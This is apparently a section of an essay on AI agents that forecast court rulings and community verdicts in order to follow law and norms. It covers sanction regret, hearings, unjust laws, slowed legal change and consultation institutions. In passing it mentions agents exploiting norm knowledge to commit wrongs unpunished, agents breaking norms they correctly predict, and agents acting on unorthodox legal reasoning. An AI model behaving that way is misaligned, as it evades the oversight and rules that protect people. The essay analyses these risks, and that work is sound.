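Hart's argument convincingly explains why people should obey the law, but it leaves room for prediction as evidence of what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that officials and others may be justified in predicting rulings when the law is uncertain, even if Holmes was wrong about what law is. They also warn that an agent relying on its own legal reasoning might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them, whereas a forecast ties it to a human authority.

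They add that the forecast must exclude some evidence even though it would help predict the ruling. An agent shouldn't conclude that an act is lawful because the agent could bribe the judge, hide the evidence or obtain a pardon. American federal courts already face a similar restriction. When state law is unclear, they predict how the state's highest court would rule, which lawyers call an Erie guess, and it would be improper to base that guess on the fact that the swing judge takes bribes.

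This is a problem for the accuracy figures, because a model could improve its score on actual rulings by using facts that a law-abiding system ought to ignore. In Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes appeal, for example, it would have helped to know that the judges favoured sympathetic defendants, but whether a defendant is likeable has no bearing on whether his conduct was lawful. Researchers could test whether a model uses such facts by changing only those details in a case and checking whether its forecast changes.

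A forecaster also has no ruling to predict for some legal duties. O'Keefe and colleagues mention rules that bind the executive branch of the US government but are unlikely ever to come before a court. An agent that treated the lack of a likely ruling as permission would ignore these rules.

### Being blamed and deserving it

Adam Smith drew a related distinction between being blamed and deserving blame. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell discuss it in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on how AI agents could take part in democratic societies. Smith's moral person avoids an act that deserves blame even if nobody will ever blame her for it. She imagines how a fair and well-informed observer would judge her, and that judgment can differ from her neighbours'.

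The essay turns part of this idea into a measure called sanction regret. It counts how many more punishable acts an agent commits than one that follows the community's settled norms, giving less weight to acts further in the future. A violation counts even if nobody punishes it, so the measure would detect an agent that used its knowledge of the norms to find wrongs it could get away with.

An AI system that defers to predicted verdicts would miss an act that deserves blame but that the community accepts, because the community's own classification is the standard. Real communities often lack the impartiality of Adam Smith's observer. A designer could instead ask a model what a fair and fully informed jury would say, which is closer to what Smith had in mind, but researchers have few verdicts from such juries to compare with the answers. Accuracy on real verdicts and surveys mostly measures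 how well a model predicts the blame people actually assign.

### What a hearing provides

People in court can tell their side, challenge the evidence and get reasons for the ruling that they can use in an appeal. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay quotes a description of courts as places where "people's relationships as civic equals are enacted". A forecast, however accurate, provides none of this. People would not accept a prison sentence without a trial just because a model gave a 99.9% probability of conviction.

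How much this objection matters depends on what the forecast replaces. No hearing would take place before a robot or a human worker chose a route past a vase, and if the robot chooses badly, the owner can still complain, sue and be heard. But if a welfare office refuses a claim because a model predicts that the tribunal would reject it, and the claimant has no realistic way to appeal, the forecast has replaced the hearing. The objection is decisive in that case, but when a system is deciding how to behave, it mainly supports keeping records and leaving people free to challenge the result.

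An explanation would make such a challenge easier. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call predicting judgments a crucial task for these agents but "not the whole picture", because legal decisions also need explanations. One method they describe diagrams the arguments in a case and links each one to the conclusion it supports, so that a reader can check every step. Researchers have applied it to American trade secret law and the ownership of wild animals. A sound chain of arguments would give the affected person something to dispute, though the model might have reached its forecast another way.

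### Accurate forecasts of an unjust institution

In the 1850s, an accurate model of the American federal courts would have predicted rulings against anyone who helped an enslaved person escape. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made such help a crime and allowed officials to order bystanders to assist in a capture. Improving the model's accuracy would only have made it reproduce the law's injustice more reliably.

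Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, concedes part of this objection. He proposes law as the main source of values for AI systems, while accepting that it partly reflects who happened to hold political power. He argues that the alternatives are worse because surveys, paid raters and AI developers' beliefs all lack an accepted way to combine people's disagreements into one answer. Legislatures and courts have one, and public law also has democratic endorsement.

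That is a reasonable argument for preferring law to a developer's opinions in a working democracy. It is much weaker where people subject to the law have no vote, as was the case for enslaved people. Data on what a society approves of won't reveal this problem alone. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that records of preferences show what people chose but not why. In such records, a society's rejection of slavery looks like any other change of taste. To recognise it as progress, a system would need to represent people's reasons for changing their minds.

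Designers can limit the harm from deferring to predicted verdicts by using them only to rule actions out. The agents that O'Keefe and colleagues propose refuse to break the law but don't have to do everything it allows. A predicted approval would then remove one objection to an act but wouldn't be a reason to do it, so an agent could still refuse to do something lawful but cruel. This safeguard would not have helped under the US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which prohibited helping people escape slavery and could require bystanders to help capture them.

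O'Keefe and colleagues say that an agent should probably be able to take some actions it predicts may be unlawful, partly because some disobedience is likely necessary for legal systems to evolve. They leave open who would decide which laws an agent may break. High accuracy doesn't settle that question, because a model could be just as accurate at predicting the rulings of a court that nobody should obey.

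### Could reliance on forecasts stop the law from changing?

Stiglitz expects accurate forecasts to help people comply with laws they might otherwise misunderstand, discourage hopeless claims, and bring the two sides of a dispute close enough to settle. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. once began announcing earlier which judges would hear each case, hoping that better informed parties would settle more often.

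Stiglitz worries that the law changes mainly when people bring cases they will probably lose. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court had allowed racial segregation as long as the separate facilities were equal. Thurgood Marshall, who led the legal campaign against segregated schools, doubted that a majority of the justices would overturn *Plessy*. Stiglitz thinks a model trained on past decisions would probably have predicted that Marshall's side would lose *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case that ended legal segregation in schools.

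Marshall's side went ahead despite its doubts, so a pessimistic forecast might not have stopped the case. Stiglitz therefore expects forecasts to slow legal change rather than end it. He thinks most of the loss would come from small cases that no newspaper covers, in which judges adapt old rules to new facts. Courts would also publish fewer reasons for later judges and citizens to use. He cites research showing that state courts now decide fewer disputes over online consumer contracts, which has slowed the development of that area of law.

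Forecasts that discourage people from challenging an outdated rule could delay its fall by years. Suppose ten people a year challenge the rule, each with an independent 5% chance of success. The rule then has a 40% chance of falling in any given year, and the average wait is two and a half years. If the forecasts persuade nine of the ten to settle or give up, the annual chance drops to 5% and the average wait rises to 20 years. During that wait, the old rulings remain the model's evidence, so its forecast of defeat still looks sound.

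AI agents could add to this effect, because an agent that avoids everything a court might condemn gives the court no reason to reconsider. O'Keefe and colleagues raise a similar concern about enforcement in their workshop report. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules, and automatic compliance could lead to rules being applied more strictly than legislators ever expected.

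An agent can help people who openly want to challenge a rule, and tell them that a low chance of winning isn't always a reason to give up. This is a better way to produce test cases than having agents break the law on their own initiative. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists the relevant skill of distinguishing deliberate departures from a norm, meant to contest it, from ordinary failures to comply. Stiglitz notes that courts could also make themselves harder to predict by changing when they name the judges or whether opinions identify their authors. They would give up some of the benefits of prediction to keep a supply of new cases.

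### Right verdicts for bad reasons

A model may also agree with a community for reasons the community would reject. Suppose a hospital's AI agent correctly predicts that staff would approve of sending a patient's file to the doctor treating her. It might have learned that doctors need such files, or that staff approve of polite requests. If all the polite requests in the test came from treating doctors, an agent that had learned either rule would get a perfect score, but one that had learned the second would also send the file to an insurance salesman who asked politely.

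Researchers seldom test for this. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models.

| What the papers tested or used | Papers, out of 69 |
|---|---|
| The model's verdicts | 68 |
| A comparison with supposedly correct answers | 52 |
| The model's justifications | 33 |
| Whether verdicts fell within a reasonable range | 10 |
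| Whether the model could tell that it needed more information | 3 |

The last row matters most here because the decision rule works only if the system can identify which questions it can't answer without more information. The search ended in July 2025, so it missed later work, but the gap was large.

By the survey's count, only one paper required a model to pick out the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information. Nearly all the others described situations in a way that already highlighted what was at stake. An agent at work has to notice this for itself. If it has 100 opportunities to do something wrongful, notices that a norm is at stake in 80 of them, and judges 95% of those correctly, it will avoid 76 of the wrongful acts. A test that pointed out the norm every time would have put its accuracy at 95%. The robot originally had this problem, because nothing in its reward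 drew attention to the vase.

Snoswell and colleagues also object to judging models against a single correct answer, because reasonable people often disagree about moral questions. This is less of a problem for predicted verdicts, because how a given court ruled or how 500 people voted is a matter of record, even if the moral question itself, such as whether euthanasia is wrong, may have no agreed answer. A model can also predict disagreement among the voters.

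A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer, so varying the facts, as with the sympathetic defendant, is a more reliable test. In the hospital example, a researcher would send a rude request from the treating doctor and a polite one from the salesman. A model that passed might still not act on its verdicts, because agents that predict a norm correctly sometimes break it.

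### Agents that can consult the law

None of the three main constructive proposals relies on forecasting alone. Nay values law for its methods as much as its content. Legislators can't foresee every case any more than AI designers can, so lawyers have developed standards and ways of interpreting vague instructions, and courts resolve what remains unclear. An AI system could learn from how people have applied these tools. When it is unsure, a legal expert can give an answer, and a court can ultimately confirm or correct that answer. This makes law easier to check than most sources of values, though the correction may come years after the act.

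O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to treat a selected set of laws as firm limits on what they will do for their principals, starting with high-stakes work such as government. Laws against murder and constitutional violations would take priority over minor ones such as jaywalking rules. They ask developers to show that their agents follow these laws, and they also consider ways to make violations less harmful, such as letting a person cancel a contract that a lawless agent misled her into signing. Cancellation would reduce the loss $L$ in the decision rule. If it undid 90% of a loss of 100, the chance of approval needed to act without asking would fall from 98% to 80%. An injury or a leaked secret can't be undone, so the same forecast may be good enough for making a purchase but not for disclosing a medical record.

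*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* notes that many offences depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to an AI system. A forecast based on past human cases may therefore be unreliable for an AI system's act, even when the act looks familiar. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that new laws will probably be necessary.

In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose new bodies that would make it easier for AI agents to ask what a community's standards require. These Model Specification Institutions would write down the standards, publish examples of how they apply, and answer agents' questions. In one scenario, an AI agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer, and a local politician urges it to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. The retailers' trade association might already have a standard against giving in to political pressure,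 which would settle the matter. If the politician instead complained that the supplier used unfair labour practices, the agent might send the question to a human jury, or to a model that predicts the jury's answer and is regularly checked against real cases.

Such a service could change the decision more than a better forecaster would. If it reduced the loss from asking from 2 to 0.1, a system with an 82% chance of approval should ask whenever the loss from a disapproved action exceeded about 0.6, instead of 11. The system could then ask about almost any important decision it was uncertain about. Asking helps only if the answers are better than the system's own forecasts, and a model that predicts a jury may make the same mistakes as the system.

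Regular checks are therefore essential, but they don't need to be numerous. If the service answered 100,000 questions a year and also sent a random 1% to human juries, it would have 1,000 comparisons, enough to measure an error rate of 2% with a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. Random selection matters because people would otherwise tend to challenge only the answers they disliked. The checks would also reveal a change in the community's norms within months, which no test on old verdicts can do.

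It is less clear who should run these institutions. The essay says that AI developers must not choose the members, and that communities should select them by democratic procedures, as they do judges and jurors. But a trade association, which the essay gives as an example, might well adopt standards that suit retailers better than their suppliers or customers. As a safeguard, the essay proposes that a city, state or country could impose legal requirements where it doesn't want to leave the choice to private groups. These institutions don't exist yet, so nobody knows how often their juries would agree with each other, or how long an agent would have to wait for an answer.
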